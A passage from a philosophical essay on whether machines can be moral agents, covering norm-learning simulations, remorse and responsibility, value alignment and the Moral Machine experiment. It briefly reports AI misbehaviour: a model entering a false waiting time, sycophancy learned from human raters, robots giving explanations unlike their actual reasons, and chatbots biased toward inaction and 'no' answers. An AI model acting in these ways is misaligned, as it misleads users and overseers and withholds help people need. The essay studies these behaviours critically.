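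By the end, the newcomer had found 83% of the five real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real. One imaginary rule forbade moving when the river was more than 55% polluted. Nobody had ever broken it, but only because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty. The newcomer's mistake resembles that of the child who taps the box, and it is safer than missing a real rule if following the imaginary ones does little harm. It would be more serious if a care robot never entered a bedroom after dark because it had never seen a nurse need to do so.

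Prohibitions survived when new agents gradually replaced the old ones, but the group forgot its duties, which newcomers had fewer chances to learn. Groups that started with no rules came to agree on some, many of them silly. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built in the agents' motive to comply, which a parent cannot do with a child. Their agents therefore need no punishment, but they still cannot distinguish a rule that protects someone from one that everybody just happens to follow.

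More recent experiments use language models as the agents. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired models, which scored points if both picked the same name from a list. Whole populations settled on one name without central direction, and a committed minority could sometimes replace it with another. This shared pattern of behaviour is not yet a norm in the full sense, because no model had to demand anything of another.

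### Morality as fitting in

Joel Leibo, who worked on the berry experiments, has since developed a broader theory with his colleagues. They call conduct appropriate if it fits what a community accepts in a given situation, so a joke may be appropriate in a comedy club but not in a kindergarten. Norms determine what is appropriate among strangers, while friends rely more on their own history, as when they take turns paying for dinner. People can state some norms as rules but can only recognise others case by case, such as how close to stand to somebody. In this theory, people make decisions much as a language model continues a text, with the brain filling in what usually comes next, given the situation and what the person remembers.

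Leibo and colleagues also reject the common AI alignment aim of finding values that everyone would share if they thought hard enough. They think people can live together without such values, because norms, courts and legislatures keep their disagreements from escalating. They want many AI systems, each adapted by the community that uses it, instead of one system designed to please everyone.

They seem to contradict Turiel on one point. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, they hold that people feel breaches of rules specific to their own culture as strongly as breaches of rules found everywhere, and do not easily tell the two kinds apart. The answers about the flag support them, while the answers about pyjamas support Turiel. But how strongly people feel about a breach may not match what they say about the rule on reflection. A widow may be more upset by a guest who wears yellow to the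 funeral than by one who steals an umbrella, and still agree when asked that yellow would be fine in a country where mourners wore it.

Leibo and colleagues do not claim that appropriate conduct is always good. Slavery was once considered appropriate, and they cite research by Linda Babcock and others finding that women get more than their share of necessary but thankless tasks at work, partly because colleagues ask them more often. An office assistant program that had learned the office's norms perfectly might therefore keep asking a woman to take the minutes. The theory explains how people know what others will accept, which is a large part of living among them, but it leaves open whether others should accept it.

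### What gets punished and what is wrong

These experiments weaken one reason for thinking that a moral machine needs a living body. The simulated agents had no bodies to keep alive, but they learned among others, enforced norms on one another and, in some cases, passed them on to newcomers. This simple form of social embedding may lack something important, since being zapped differs from being blamed, and people blame only those they consider responsible.

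The greater difficulty is that people sanction only what they are willing and able to object to. If a manager's staff are too frightened to complain when she belittles them, a learner like Vinitsky and colleagues' would record their silence as approval. Or suppose a robot in a nursing home often blocks the corridor and is rough when it lifts a woman with dementia. The nurses tell it off for blocking the corridor, but they never see the lifting, and the woman cannot complain. The robot will learn to keep the corridor clear but not to lift her gently.

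Language models trained on people's judgements of their answers have a version of this problem. If the judges like to be agreed with, the models will learn to agree.

Turiel's questions suggest a way to test what such a machine has learned. A tester could tell the robot that the nurses no longer mind if it parks in the corridor or lifts the woman roughly, then watch what it does. If it starts parking in the corridor but still lifts her gently, it has correctly distinguished the two rules. Asking it about the rules would not be enough, since a robot with a language model could have learned the right answers from text.

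The reactions of the people present nearly settle whether an act breaks a convention. If nobody on the ward minds being called by their first name, it is not rude to do it. But their reactions are only evidence of whether an act is harmful, and the robot needs another source, such as someone whose job is to check on residents who cannot speak for themselves, or knowledge of what hurts a frail body.

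## Responsibility, remorse and moral authority

If a nurse found that the robot had been lifting the woman with dementia too roughly, its engineers could probably correct the fault by the evening. The woman's family might still want somebody to be sorry. They would expect a human carer to feel remorse, apologise and answer for himself, but fixing the robot involves none of these. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that nothing incapable of remorse can act ethically, and that engineers who try to build ethics into machines have misunderstood what ethics is. He takes his main ideas from the philosopher Raimond Gaita.

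### The son, the mortgage and the car

Sparrow begins with Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though in private he has often put his family first. He left no instructions, so Adam, an only child, has to decide. If the doctors stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam loves his father and does not know what to do. A friend tells him about a phone app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. It accurately reproduces the advice a panel of experts would give. Adam enters the details, does what the app suggests and sleeps well that night.

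Brian wants to know what it would cost to pay off a mortgage. He struggles with compound interest, so he uses an app that an accountant friend recommends. Charles's car makes a funny noise and sometimes won't start. He takes it to a garage that a friend trusts and follows the engineer's advice without further thought.

Sparrow expects readers to approve of Brian and Charles, who would have been foolish to ignore good advice, but to find Adam's thinking shallow. If the garage was wrong, Charles can tell himself that he made a sensible choice on the information he had. If Adam later thinks he chose wrongly, he cannot console himself in this way, and his remorse will be about his own decision rather than the app.

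The fact that Adam barely thinks is a better explanation than the higher stakes for why his case seems different. If Charles's brakes were failing and he drove children to school, he would still do well to take the engineer's word. But if Adam had asked the app for the considerations on each side, sat up all night beside his father and then made up his mind, few people would call him shallow. Sparrow allows for this, since he accepts that people can properly ask for moral advice and that anyone can supply facts or a helpful way of framing a problem. The example is therefore a good argument against handing over a moral decision, but it would apply equally if Adam had handed his to a bishop. To show that machines cannot be moral, Sparrow needs the two arguments he takes from Gaita.

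### Decisions that belong to somebody

Sparrow thinks moral questions have right and wrong answers, as sums do, because Adam cannot make his choice right just by approving of it. But any competent person could do Brian's sum for him, whereas Adam must make his moral decision himself. How well he decides also depends on his character, and people describe moral thinking as deep or shallow, compassionate or mean. Tiredness may cause a mistake in a sum, but on Gaita's account sentimentality is itself a mistake in a moral judgement.

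Sparrow's argument about machines can be set out in four steps:

1. A moral decision is always a decision for a particular someone, who has to live with having made it.
2. Living with it includes being able to feel remorse if it was wrong.
3. Machines cannot feel remorse.
4. So a machine's decisions are never moral decisions for the machine, however good their results.

He thinks a machine could be capable of remorse only if it made sense to say that guilt had blighted its life, that forgiveness had transformed it, or that people should pity the machine for having become a wrongdoer. He says machines will not meet this standard for the foreseeable future, and he struggles to imagine that they ever could. He accepts that machines will make choices with better or worse consequences. But he thinks people will still be doing all the ethics, and that designers or users will be responsible for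 whatever the machines do, including what those designers or users could not anticipate.

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies by changing the story. An AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is stuck and running out of time, but flipping a coin seems flippant to him. Nobody knows his father better than Adam does, and he concludes that Hal knows Adam best. He takes Hal's advice, aware that no answer is perfect and that the responsibility is his.

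Most people would probably criticise this Adam less. But Hal could know Adam well without knowing what he should do. An assistant that knew Ruth equally well might have predicted that she would take the shift and forget about Sam. To advise her well, it would also have needed to know what she owed Sam, which it could not have learned from data about her habits. Gogoshin partly accepts this, and says that a good adviser should also point out considerations that the person has missed. Adam remains responsible in both versions, so the example of Hal does not undermine Sparrow's first step. Gogoshin has a better reply to the claim about remorse.

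### Whether acting rightly requires remorse

Gogoshin points out that dilemmas are only a small part of moral life. People usually know what they ought to do but go wrong through weakness of will, selfishness, impulsiveness or inattention. Remorse helps because people hold back when they imagine feeling guilty, and often reform when they do feel guilty. But a machine might notice what matters and be moved by it in some other way. Gogoshin thinks a machine would be more likely than a flesh-and-blood person to follow its own advice. That was optimistic, since the language model that played Dana in the hospital office often entered the false waiting time after judging that she should report the true one.

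Remorse made Ruth pick up the phone in her lunch break, and it may make her more careful next time. Engineers could get both effects from a machine without remorse, by having it look for ways to repair any harm it causes and by retraining it on its mistakes. The patients with adult prefrontal damage also show that some moral judgement can survive a severe loss of guilt, at least in people who grew up feeling guilt.

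But Ruth's remorse also showed Sam that she cared about his morning, and this is harder to replace. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) describes a fictional town with two robots. SentiBot knocks over a display of delicate artwork while trying to help a lost child. It blushes and says in a trembling voice that it is mortified. ContraX makes a budget mistake that leaves the town's education fund short. It coolly accepts complete responsibility and proposes to analyse the error and prevent another. Some townspeople find ContraX disturbing, while others like its focus on putting things right.

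A headteacher short of money would have more use for ContraX. But if Ruth had answered Sam in the same tone, he might have got his lift and still felt that she didn't care. It is reasonable for him to want her to care because they are neighbours. People don't usually want that kind of relationship with whatever calculates the school budget.

So a machine could reliably do the right thing without being capable of remorse. Sparrow can accept this, because he denies machines full moral agency, not functional morality. But his requirement is puzzling when applied to someone who never does wrong. She never feels remorse, so it is not obvious why the capacity for it should make her decisions moral. Sparrow's best answer is probably that she takes her decisions seriously partly because she knows she could become guilty. That is plausible for humans, but it does not rule out that something else could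 make an agent take a decision seriously.

### A life behind the words

Gaita's other argument concerns moral advice, which Sparrow thinks is most valuable when it comes from somebody who has faced a similar decision. Two people may say the same sentence, but only one of them may have something to say. This depends partly on the lives they have led and partly on their faces, eyes and tone of voice, which show whether they stand behind their words. A thought that is profound when a very good person expresses it can be banal when printed on a tea towel. Sparrow adds that if moral truths worked like scientific ones, a short handout telling people to be honest and not to hurt others would be enough to teach ethics.

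A machine has no such life or face. Sparrow concludes that nothing could distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one, so neither word applies to machines. In his view, a machine can give moral advice only in the way a book can. He also concludes that no collection of ethical statements could teach a machine to be ethical, because the value of such statements depends on who makes them and when.

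Gogoshin allows that someone might read a moral message on a tea towel, know that it was probably put there to sell the towel, and still decide to live by it. An anonymous note saying that Sam had waited for an hour and that Ruth could have phoned would have given her the same reason to apologise as Sam's complaint did. She could have checked this for herself, so it would not have mattered who wrote the note.

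A speaker's authority matters more when the listener cannot check what she says. A woman who had to decide whether to end her father's treatment can tell Adam what it is like to live with the decision, and he has to take her word for it. A language model has no such experience, but it can pass on what many people in her position have written. Adam can then learn about a wider range of experiences than one friend could describe, although no particular person vouches for them.

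Faces may matter less than Sparrow thinks. People take moral guidance from the letters of prisoners and dissidents they have never seen or heard, because they know what these writers went through. More importantly, an agent can act well without the authority to advise others. A twelve-year-old boy who hands in a lost wallet has done the right thing, even if nobody would ask his advice about life support.

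### Doubting a machine and doubting a stranger

Sparrow also uses faces and bodies to argue that nobody could be justified in attributing remorse to a machine. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that we normally see the sadness in a crying stranger's face rather than infer it from her tears, except in special settings such as the theatre. He thinks no amount of output from a machine could remove the doubt about whether anything lay behind it. If we can never tell real machine remorse from fake, he argues, it makes no sense to attribute remorse to machines.

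In Stenseke's story, a teenager called Lukas suggests that SentiBot might only be pretending to feel, and a psychologist asks him what proof anyone has that *he* is not pretending. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, discuss a philosophical version of her reply. On this argument, people attribute minds to one another based on what they can observe, so they should in practice treat a machine that showed all the same signs as if it had a mind too. Behdadi and Munthe add that it would be better to mistakenly treat some machines as moral agents than to exclude any that were.

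Lukas has the stronger case about today's machines. He has the same kind of brain as the psychologist, and nobody designed him to look sorry. A language model has learned from an enormous number of human apologies, so it would produce a convincing one whether or not it felt anything. That makes it more like an actor in a theatre, which is Sparrow's own exception, than a stranger in the street. But this is a difference in the strength of the evidence, which can change. A machine's output might never settle the question, but researchers could look inside the machine for a state that arises when it learns it has hurt someone, lasts, and changes its behaviour even when nobody is checking. That would be evidence of something that worked like remorse, though not proof that the machine felt it.

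Sparrow would accept that a machine could feel remorse if its expressions and its place in our daily lives gave it the same moral reality as a person, though he suspects it would then be unclear whether it was still a machine. His position is therefore less absolute than his title, because he rules out moral machines only as long as they remain very unlike us.

The precaution that Behdadi and Munthe recommend also has a drawback. If a hospital wrongly held its robot responsible, the managers who had set the robot up badly might escape blame.

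### Starting from blame

Sparrow asks whether a machine has what it needs to deserve blame. Other philosophers start with the practice of blaming. In his 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment", P. F. Strawson addressed the old worry that nobody is responsible for anything if earlier causes determine everything people do. He focused on what he called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. A man whose hand is stepped on may feel as much pain if it was an accident as if it was done out of contempt, but he has reason to resent it only if it was done out of contempt.

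Strawson noticed that resentment can give way for two different reasons. If an ambulance had taken Ruth to hospital that morning, Sam would have stopped resenting what she did but would still have regarded her as a responsible neighbour. If Ruth had dementia, he would stop expecting her to keep promises and would book a taxi in future. Strawson called the second response the objective attitude, in which we manage, treat or train somebody instead of resenting them. He did not think a theory about causes could, or should, persuade people to take it towards everyone all the time.

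People mostly take the objective attitude to machines. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, uses recent work in Strawson's tradition to ask how else they might respond. He draws on the philosopher David Shoemaker, who distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. Applied to the robot that lifted the woman roughly, they raise different questions:

- **Attributability:** did the roughness come from the robot's settled way of doing things, or was it a fluke?
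- **Answerability:** can the robot give its reasons for lifting her like that?
- **Accountability:** is it appropriate to resent or punish the robot for it?

Attributability in a thin sense is easy to apply to a robot, but answerability depends on whether the robot's explanation of its action is the true one. In *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, Champagne warns that a robot can act on one set of principles and report another, because the parts that produce the most trusted explanations need not be the ones that do the task.

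Accountability is the hardest kind of responsibility to apply to machines. Tigard defends methods that work through their consequences, such as sanctioning a machine so that it learns to behave differently. He points out that we fine companies even though they are unlikely to respond with the right sort of feeling. But he expects sanctions to work less well on a system more intelligent than people. He also concedes that punishment aimed at its effects does not fully capture moral blame and might not distinguish wrongdoers from others. In a later reply to critics, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, he accepts that machines are not candidates for the kinds of responsibility we ascribe to one another, but maintains that our attitudes and practices can adapt to them. This seems right, although much of what he defends is close to what Strawson would call training.

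Champagne objects that holding someone responsible does not make that person responsible. He imagines a tourist whom officials in China wrongly accuse of spying. Over a billion people see the story on television and blame him, but their blame does not give him knowledge of the secret briefcase the officials want him to hand over. Champagne argues that blame likewise cannot give a robot the mental states it lacks. He adds that robots have no "skin in the game", because they have nothing vital to lose.

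The tourist is a good counterexample to the idea that blame creates guilt, but a follower of Strawson does not have to accept that idea. The practice of blaming includes asking whether the accused person did what they are blamed for, so its participants can say that a billion people who blamed an innocent person were wrong by their own standards.

Another of Champagne's examples supports the opposing view more than he intends. A woman in Quebec worked as a hospital nurse for twenty years, including in the operating room, before officials discovered that she was an impostor. Champagne observes that people cared whether she was a *real* nurse, even without evidence that she had done the job badly. But she lacked only a qualification and a licence, which institutions grant, and the discovery did not change how skilled she was. If being a responsible agent is at all like being a nurse, a machine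 could fail to be one because nobody has given it the position. Institutions do, however, test candidates before licensing them, because an incompetent nurse can kill someone.

### Which practices could include machines

Behdadi and Munthe want philosophers to ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume the participants are moral agents, instead of asking what makes something a moral agent. They reviewed the debate and found that the two main camps often meant different things by "moral agent". One camp requires rationality, free will and consciousness, while the other requires only certain kinds of behaviour. Behdadi and Munthe doubt that settling this dispute would help anyone decide how to treat actual machines.

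A hospital could apply this proposal one practice at a time. An inquiry into an accident might well ask the robot for its account, since the answer could be useful and staff could compare it with other records. A nurse might be allowed to hand some duties to the robot and go home. Neither practice would imply that the patient's family should resent the robot or that the robot should be able to accept blame on the hospital's behalf. Behdadi later developed the approach in a thesis, *Nonhuman Moral Agency*, which defines moral agency as the competence to take part in practices of responsibility. On this definition, the claim that some animals and AI systems are moral agents is more plausible than people usually assume.

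The proposal is practical but leaves two difficulties. The first is what philosophers call a responsibility gap. If a machine learns to do things its makers could not predict, it may seem that neither they nor the machine can be blamed. Some philosophers suggest that a person could agree in advance to take the blame. Behdadi and Munthe reply that if the machine were an agent that deserved blame, a volunteer could not remove its guilt.

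The other difficulty is that any test strict enough to keep machines out may also exclude some people who ought to be included. If taking part required giving reasons when asked, for example, a chatbot might pass and a woman with a severe speech disorder might fail. Behdadi and Munthe do not claim to have solved this problem.

In *Towards a Transrelational Theory of Moral Agency*, Stenseke (2023) tries to combine facts about a being with its relationships. He argues that moral relationships include the features that make someone a moral agent, such as inner experience or observable behaviour, but also go beyond them. In his view, whether something is or should be a moral agent depends on both what we know about each other and what we owe each other.

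When a two-year-old bites her brother, her parents tell her to say sorry, long before she can fully mean it. They treat her as slightly more responsible than she is, partly because they owe her an upbringing and partly because this treatment helps her become responsible. But it works only because of what she is already like, and it would not work on a goldfish. Whether it would be worth treating a machine this way depends on whether the machine could become responsible too.

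Philosophers have a parallel dispute about moral patients. Torrance, in *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics*, contrasts realists, who think a being's moral status depends on its actual ability to feel satisfaction or suffering, with social-relationists, who deny that there is any objective fact of this kind. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) takes the relational side, holding that moral consideration comes from relationships rather than verified properties. But it also holds that a being should get consideration in proportion to its capacity to reflect, connect with others and respond to them, which are also properties that somebody would have to verify.

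### Keeping score and owning commitments

Two papers from 2026 deny that language models can be responsible, for nearly opposite reasons. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) starts from Wittgenstein's idea of a language game, an activity in which words count as moves that people can make correctly or incorrectly. He adds Robert Brandom's comparison of conversation to keeping score. When Ruth tells Sam that she will drive him to hospital, she takes on a commitment, and Sam keeps track of it. If she doesn't turn up, he can challenge her, and her next promise may count for less.

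According to Fenoglio, only the human keeps score in a conversation with a language model. Only people enforce the standards that make an answer correct and are accountable for acting on it, and the answer has no standing until somebody takes it up. If a chatbot says it will remind a man about his tablets and doesn't, he can call its statement false, but the model has not broken a commitment because it never had one. A more capable model would not change this, but it would make people more likely to forget it.

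Fenoglio therefore denies that any test of a model's behaviour could show that the model had taken on a commitment. To take one on, the model would need a place in a practice where others could challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements, and where it would bear the consequences. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a place.

The condition that an agent must bear consequences is a problem for Fenoglio's account of responsibility. Suppose a hospital registered its robot, investigated complaints against it and then withdrew its permission to give out medicines. The robot would have something like a place in the practice. But if this change to its settings made no difference to the robot, one could doubt that it bore any consequence. If it has to *mind* losing its permission, then the account requires an inner capacity after all.

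Keshet argues that an agent can be morally responsible only if it can have commitments, which requires that its thoughts mean something to it and that it can recognise its actions as its own. A thermometer meets neither condition. Its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Someone who hurts another person during an epileptic seizure has thoughts of his own, but the movement does not express any commitment of his, so nobody should blame him as they would blame a liar.

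Keshet thinks the free will that matters for responsibility does not require uncaused choices, but consists in acting for reasons and owning what one does. He denies that language models do either, however well they argue. A model might say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises, then justify breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding or being able to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, but Ruth felt she had to do something about what she had done once Sam had pointed it out.

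Keshet's account of commitment is more convincing than his evidence that models cannot have commitments. He relies heavily on how models produce text, and says that their training does not involve random sampling. This is true of pretraining, but developers now also let models sample answers during training and reward the better ones. Describing a model in terms of probabilities also does not rule out that it responds to reasons, which models do at least some of the time.

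Ownership over time is a better reason for doubt, since a model may keep no record of a promise after the conversation ends. But a model with a lasting record might keep track of its promises, admit when it had broken one and try to make amends. Keshet would presumably say that keeping track of a promise is not the same as owning it. He would then need to explain what the model still lacked, especially to someone like Semler, who thinks moral agency does not require consciousness.

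### A missing capacity or a missing place

Suppose the man who refused his heart medicine at three in the morning dies because the robot waited instead of phoning his daughter, and she asks who is responsible.

If the robot lacks a necessary inner capacity, as Sparrow, Champagne and Keshet believe, no decision or policy of the hospital can make it responsible. Blaming it would be a factual mistake, like convicting the tourist. A robot could be responsible only if someone built it with that capacity, and people might then fail to recognise that it had it.

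If the robot lacks only a place in the practice, people could decide to give it one, but at present that would probably do harm. The robot has no money to compensate the daughter and nothing to lose, and the hospital's managers, who decided when it should phone relatives, could blame the robot. These are good reasons to refuse it a place, whatever is going on inside it.

But responsibility cannot be only a status that people grant or refuse as they like. Courts in the American South punished enslaved people for crimes while refusing to hear their testimony against white people. This was unjust partly because enslaved people could remember, reason and answer for themselves as well as anyone in the courtroom. These capacities gave them a claim to a status that others refused them. A machine with the same capacities might have a similar claim, even if granting it was inconvenient.

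The choice between the two views also affects the necessity claim. If responsibility requires a place among people who hold one another to account, then a responsible machine needs a community almost by definition. It would not necessarily need a living body or a childhood, since people can admit a newcomer as an adult. If responsibility requires an inner capacity, the machine needs a body and an upbringing only if nothing else could produce that capacity. Sparrow comes closest to arguing that nothing else could, but his point about faces concerns how we could recognise remorse in a machine. A machine might have remorse without our being able to tell.

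## Whether existing moral practice is a fit standard

Courts that refused to hear enslaved people's testimony against white people were following the accepted practice of their time and place. If existing moral practice were a fit standard, a sentencing program that matched the practice of Georgia's courts in 1850 would have been right to ignore that testimony, a conclusion almost nobody today would accept.

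Philosophers call the mistake of inferring what people should do from what they actually do deriving an "ought" from an "is". Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, adopt a modest version of the point, that no conclusion about what anyone ought to do follows validly from premises that only describe the world. If few people tell the truth, it does not follow that lying is ethical. Nor does a majority vote for something make it right. In 1838 Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

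A defender of the standard claim could add the premise that machines ought to have our values. This would make the argument valid, but Kim and colleagues think the premise is self-defeating, because people don't want all the values they see in one another. For example, most people cheat a little, but few would want accounting software that did the same.

### Imitation and anchoring

Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways to give a machine values. A mimetic system imitates what people do, write or answer in surveys, so it would be as honest as the average person. An anchored system ties its behaviour to values that matter for their own sake, such as honesty or health. It would always be honest, apart from well-known exceptions such as lying to a gunman who asks where your wife is.

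They favour a hybrid in which ethical principles supply a test and observation supplies the facts. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, give the example of software that decides when an ambulance uses its siren:

1. The software's plan is to use the siren whenever this would get the ambulance to its destination sooner.
2. The principle is that an agent may act on a reason only if it can rationally believe that the reason would still apply if everyone who had it acted in the same way.
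3. If every ambulance followed this plan, they would all use their sirens on every trip, including trips that were not emergencies.
4. Researchers find out how drivers would react, and learn that most would start to ignore sirens.
5. The siren would then no longer get the ambulance there sooner, so the plan fails the test.

Popular opinion can matter in the same way. In some places, drivers join a busy road without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect this and make room. A self-driving car might reasonably join this way there, but it would risk a crash where other drivers don't expect it. The car's designers therefore need to know the local custom, even if they don't treat custom as the source of right and wrong.

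This is a good account of how practice can matter without being the final standard. But the siren test is a version of Kant's, so it also depends on somebody describing the action well. The test is also less decisive against slavery than it looks. Kim and colleagues have a separate principle of autonomy, which forbids enslaving people because enslavement interferes with so many of their plans. They argue that anyone who enslaves another person for some reason must accept that the other person could have the same reason to enslave him. A slaveholder could consistently reply that his reason was the other person's race, and that he would deserve the same treatment if he were Black. Answering him requires recognising that race is no reason to enslave anybody, and logic alone does not establish this.

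### The Moral Machine

Designers who want to copy human moral practice would first have to find out what it is. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) made the largest attempt so far in *The Moral Machine experiment*, which concerned whom a self-driving car should save when it cannot save everyone. Their website showed visitors a car with two possible courses, each of which would kill a different group. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, usually for 13 accidents in a row. The accidents varied in nine ways, including the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were humans or pets, and whether they were crossing legally.

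The website collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to save a young character than an old one, averaged over the other differences.

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and respondents there had a much weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster included Latin America, France and some territories once under French leadership. Its respondents favoured the young, women and the physically fit more strongly than respondents elsewhere did, but their preference for humans over pets was weaker.

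Some of these differences reflected local injustice. People in countries with more economic inequality were more inclined to save a high-status character over a low-status one. A car designed to follow local practice would therefore protect a homeless man less in the countries where he was probably already worst off. A relativist, who thinks right and wrong depend on a culture's beliefs, might have to accept this. As *The Relativistic Car* explains, a universalist thinks that if two cultures disagree about an action, it is either right in both or wrong in both, so one culture must be mistaken.

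Awad and colleagues did not recommend that governments simply adopt the results. They noted that their participants were volunteers who might not represent their countries, and that a real car could not be certain who the people involved were or who would die. They also contrasted the strong preference for sparing the young with the rules of a German ethics commission, which prohibit any distinction by age.

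A further problem is that visitors could not ask the car to treat people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put similar questions to 2,352 people in Britain and the United States, and gave about half of them this option. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

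The Moral Machine team replied that Bigman and Gray had worded their first two options in terms of killing, but the third only in terms of treating lives equally. In a follow-up with more neutral wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had set sliders for how much each factor should count, with equality at the midpoint. These visitors still favoured the young, but most often chose equality between men and women and between people of high and low status, although their earlier clicks had favoured high status.

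It is hard to say whether the clicks or the survey answers represent people's moral practice. The clicks may show prejudices that people would disown if they noticed them, while the survey answers may show what people like to think of themselves. A designer would need a reason from outside the data to choose between them. The Moral Machine team had already made such a choice by leaving race out of the accidents. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) point out in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that this omission was itself an ethical decision, and that it made the results describe people's values less accurately without ethically justifying the preferences that remained.

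### A Confucian robot and an Ubuntu robot

A click also reveals little about how somebody thinks. Like advocates of social embedding, Confucian role ethics and the southern African tradition of Ubuntu both hold that people become moral through their relationships, but a robot would learn different things from each tradition.

The philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont read Confucius as saying that people are made up of the roles they live, such as daughter, neighbour or teacher, and that to be good is to live these roles well. In the *Analects*, a governor boasts of a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers and sons cover for each other, and that this is what uprightness means there. The philosopher JeeLoo Liu has proposed principles for a Confucian robot. The first is that the robot should fulfil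 its assigned role. It should also help people become better and refuse to help with projects that bring out the worst in them.

A common saying in the Ubuntu tradition is that a person is a person through other persons. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz develops this into a theory on which right actions promote or honour harmony, which he defines as sharing a way of life with others and caring how their lives go. Wrongdoing damages a relationship, so the response should aim to repair it. Archbishop Desmond Tutu appealed to Ubuntu in defending South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which could grant amnesty to people who fully disclosed their political crimes under apartheid.

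Suppose a robot that helps an old woman at home sees her grandson take £40 from her purse. An instruction to base the robot on human relationships would not settle what it should do. A Confucian designer might want it to first urge the grandson in private to put the money back, sparing the family a public disgrace. An Ubuntu designer might want it to bring him and his grandmother together, perhaps with other relatives, so that he could admit what he had done and make up for it. If he refused to talk, the Confucian robot would still have to decide whether its role was to serve the grandmother or the household. Confucians would disagree among themselves about this, and followers of Ubuntu would disagree about when to involve the relatives.

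### Biases in language models

Developers of language models have already decided which human judgements to copy, although often not deliberately. Some human biases turn up in the models. For instance, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that people and models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars.

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with language models from 2024. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models preferred inaction more strongly than the 285 people in the first experiment. Unlike the people, the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded.

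These biases probably come from chatbot training, not simply from human writing. A version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained did not show them, while the version trained to be a chatbot showed both strongly. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour in a chatbot. People may approve of many individual cautious answers without wanting a machine that advises inaction whatever the facts are.

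In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, most of them small or a year or two old, on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The first question is whether to ask him to do it. The second is whether to stop him when he is about to do it anyway. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in the first case and die in the second, so its answers seem to depend more on avoiding intervention than on what happens to the deer.

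The models did this in 6% to 55% of pairs, and larger models did it less than smaller ones from the same family. The questions were unusually hard because Lee and colleagues had selected ones on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average rate was 30% on these questions and about 17% on a random sample of the original ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it also had the opposite fault in 23% of the pairs, where it recommended intervening in both versions.

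Social biases are less straightforward. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models and found biases about characteristics such as race and sex in all of them, but the openly released models showed a stronger preference for marginalised groups, which does not look like a copy of ordinary prejudice. Such results need caution, because Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers.

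*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that people's mental shortcuts often serve them well. So if engineers try to remove the biases they find, somebody has to decide which shortcuts a model should keep, and this is an ethical decision too.

### Who picks out the good practice

If designers copy average moral practice, they copy its faults. In 2016, for example, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users. When some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied with similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down.

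If designers copy only good practice, they need a way to identify it. Kim and colleagues discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They suggest that on a crowded New York pavement it might have learned to jostle and become a "demon wheelchair". It turned out polite because its trainers, following their own idea of good behaviour, had given it polite people to watch. If anyone had challenged that idea, the trainers would apparently have needed an ethical theory to defend it.

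Michael Walzer argues that social critics usually appeal to standards their society already professes, as the prophet Amos did when he condemned the rich of Israel for trampling on the poor. He would deny that such critics need a theory from outside. Alasdair MacIntyre makes a related point about practices such as medicine, which have their own standards of excellence. A doctor who prescribes a drug because its maker pays her is failing as a doctor, and her colleagues can say so without appealing to a general moral theory. Confucians have also criticised their tradition from within. Xunzi, who lived about two centuries after Confucius, taught that a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

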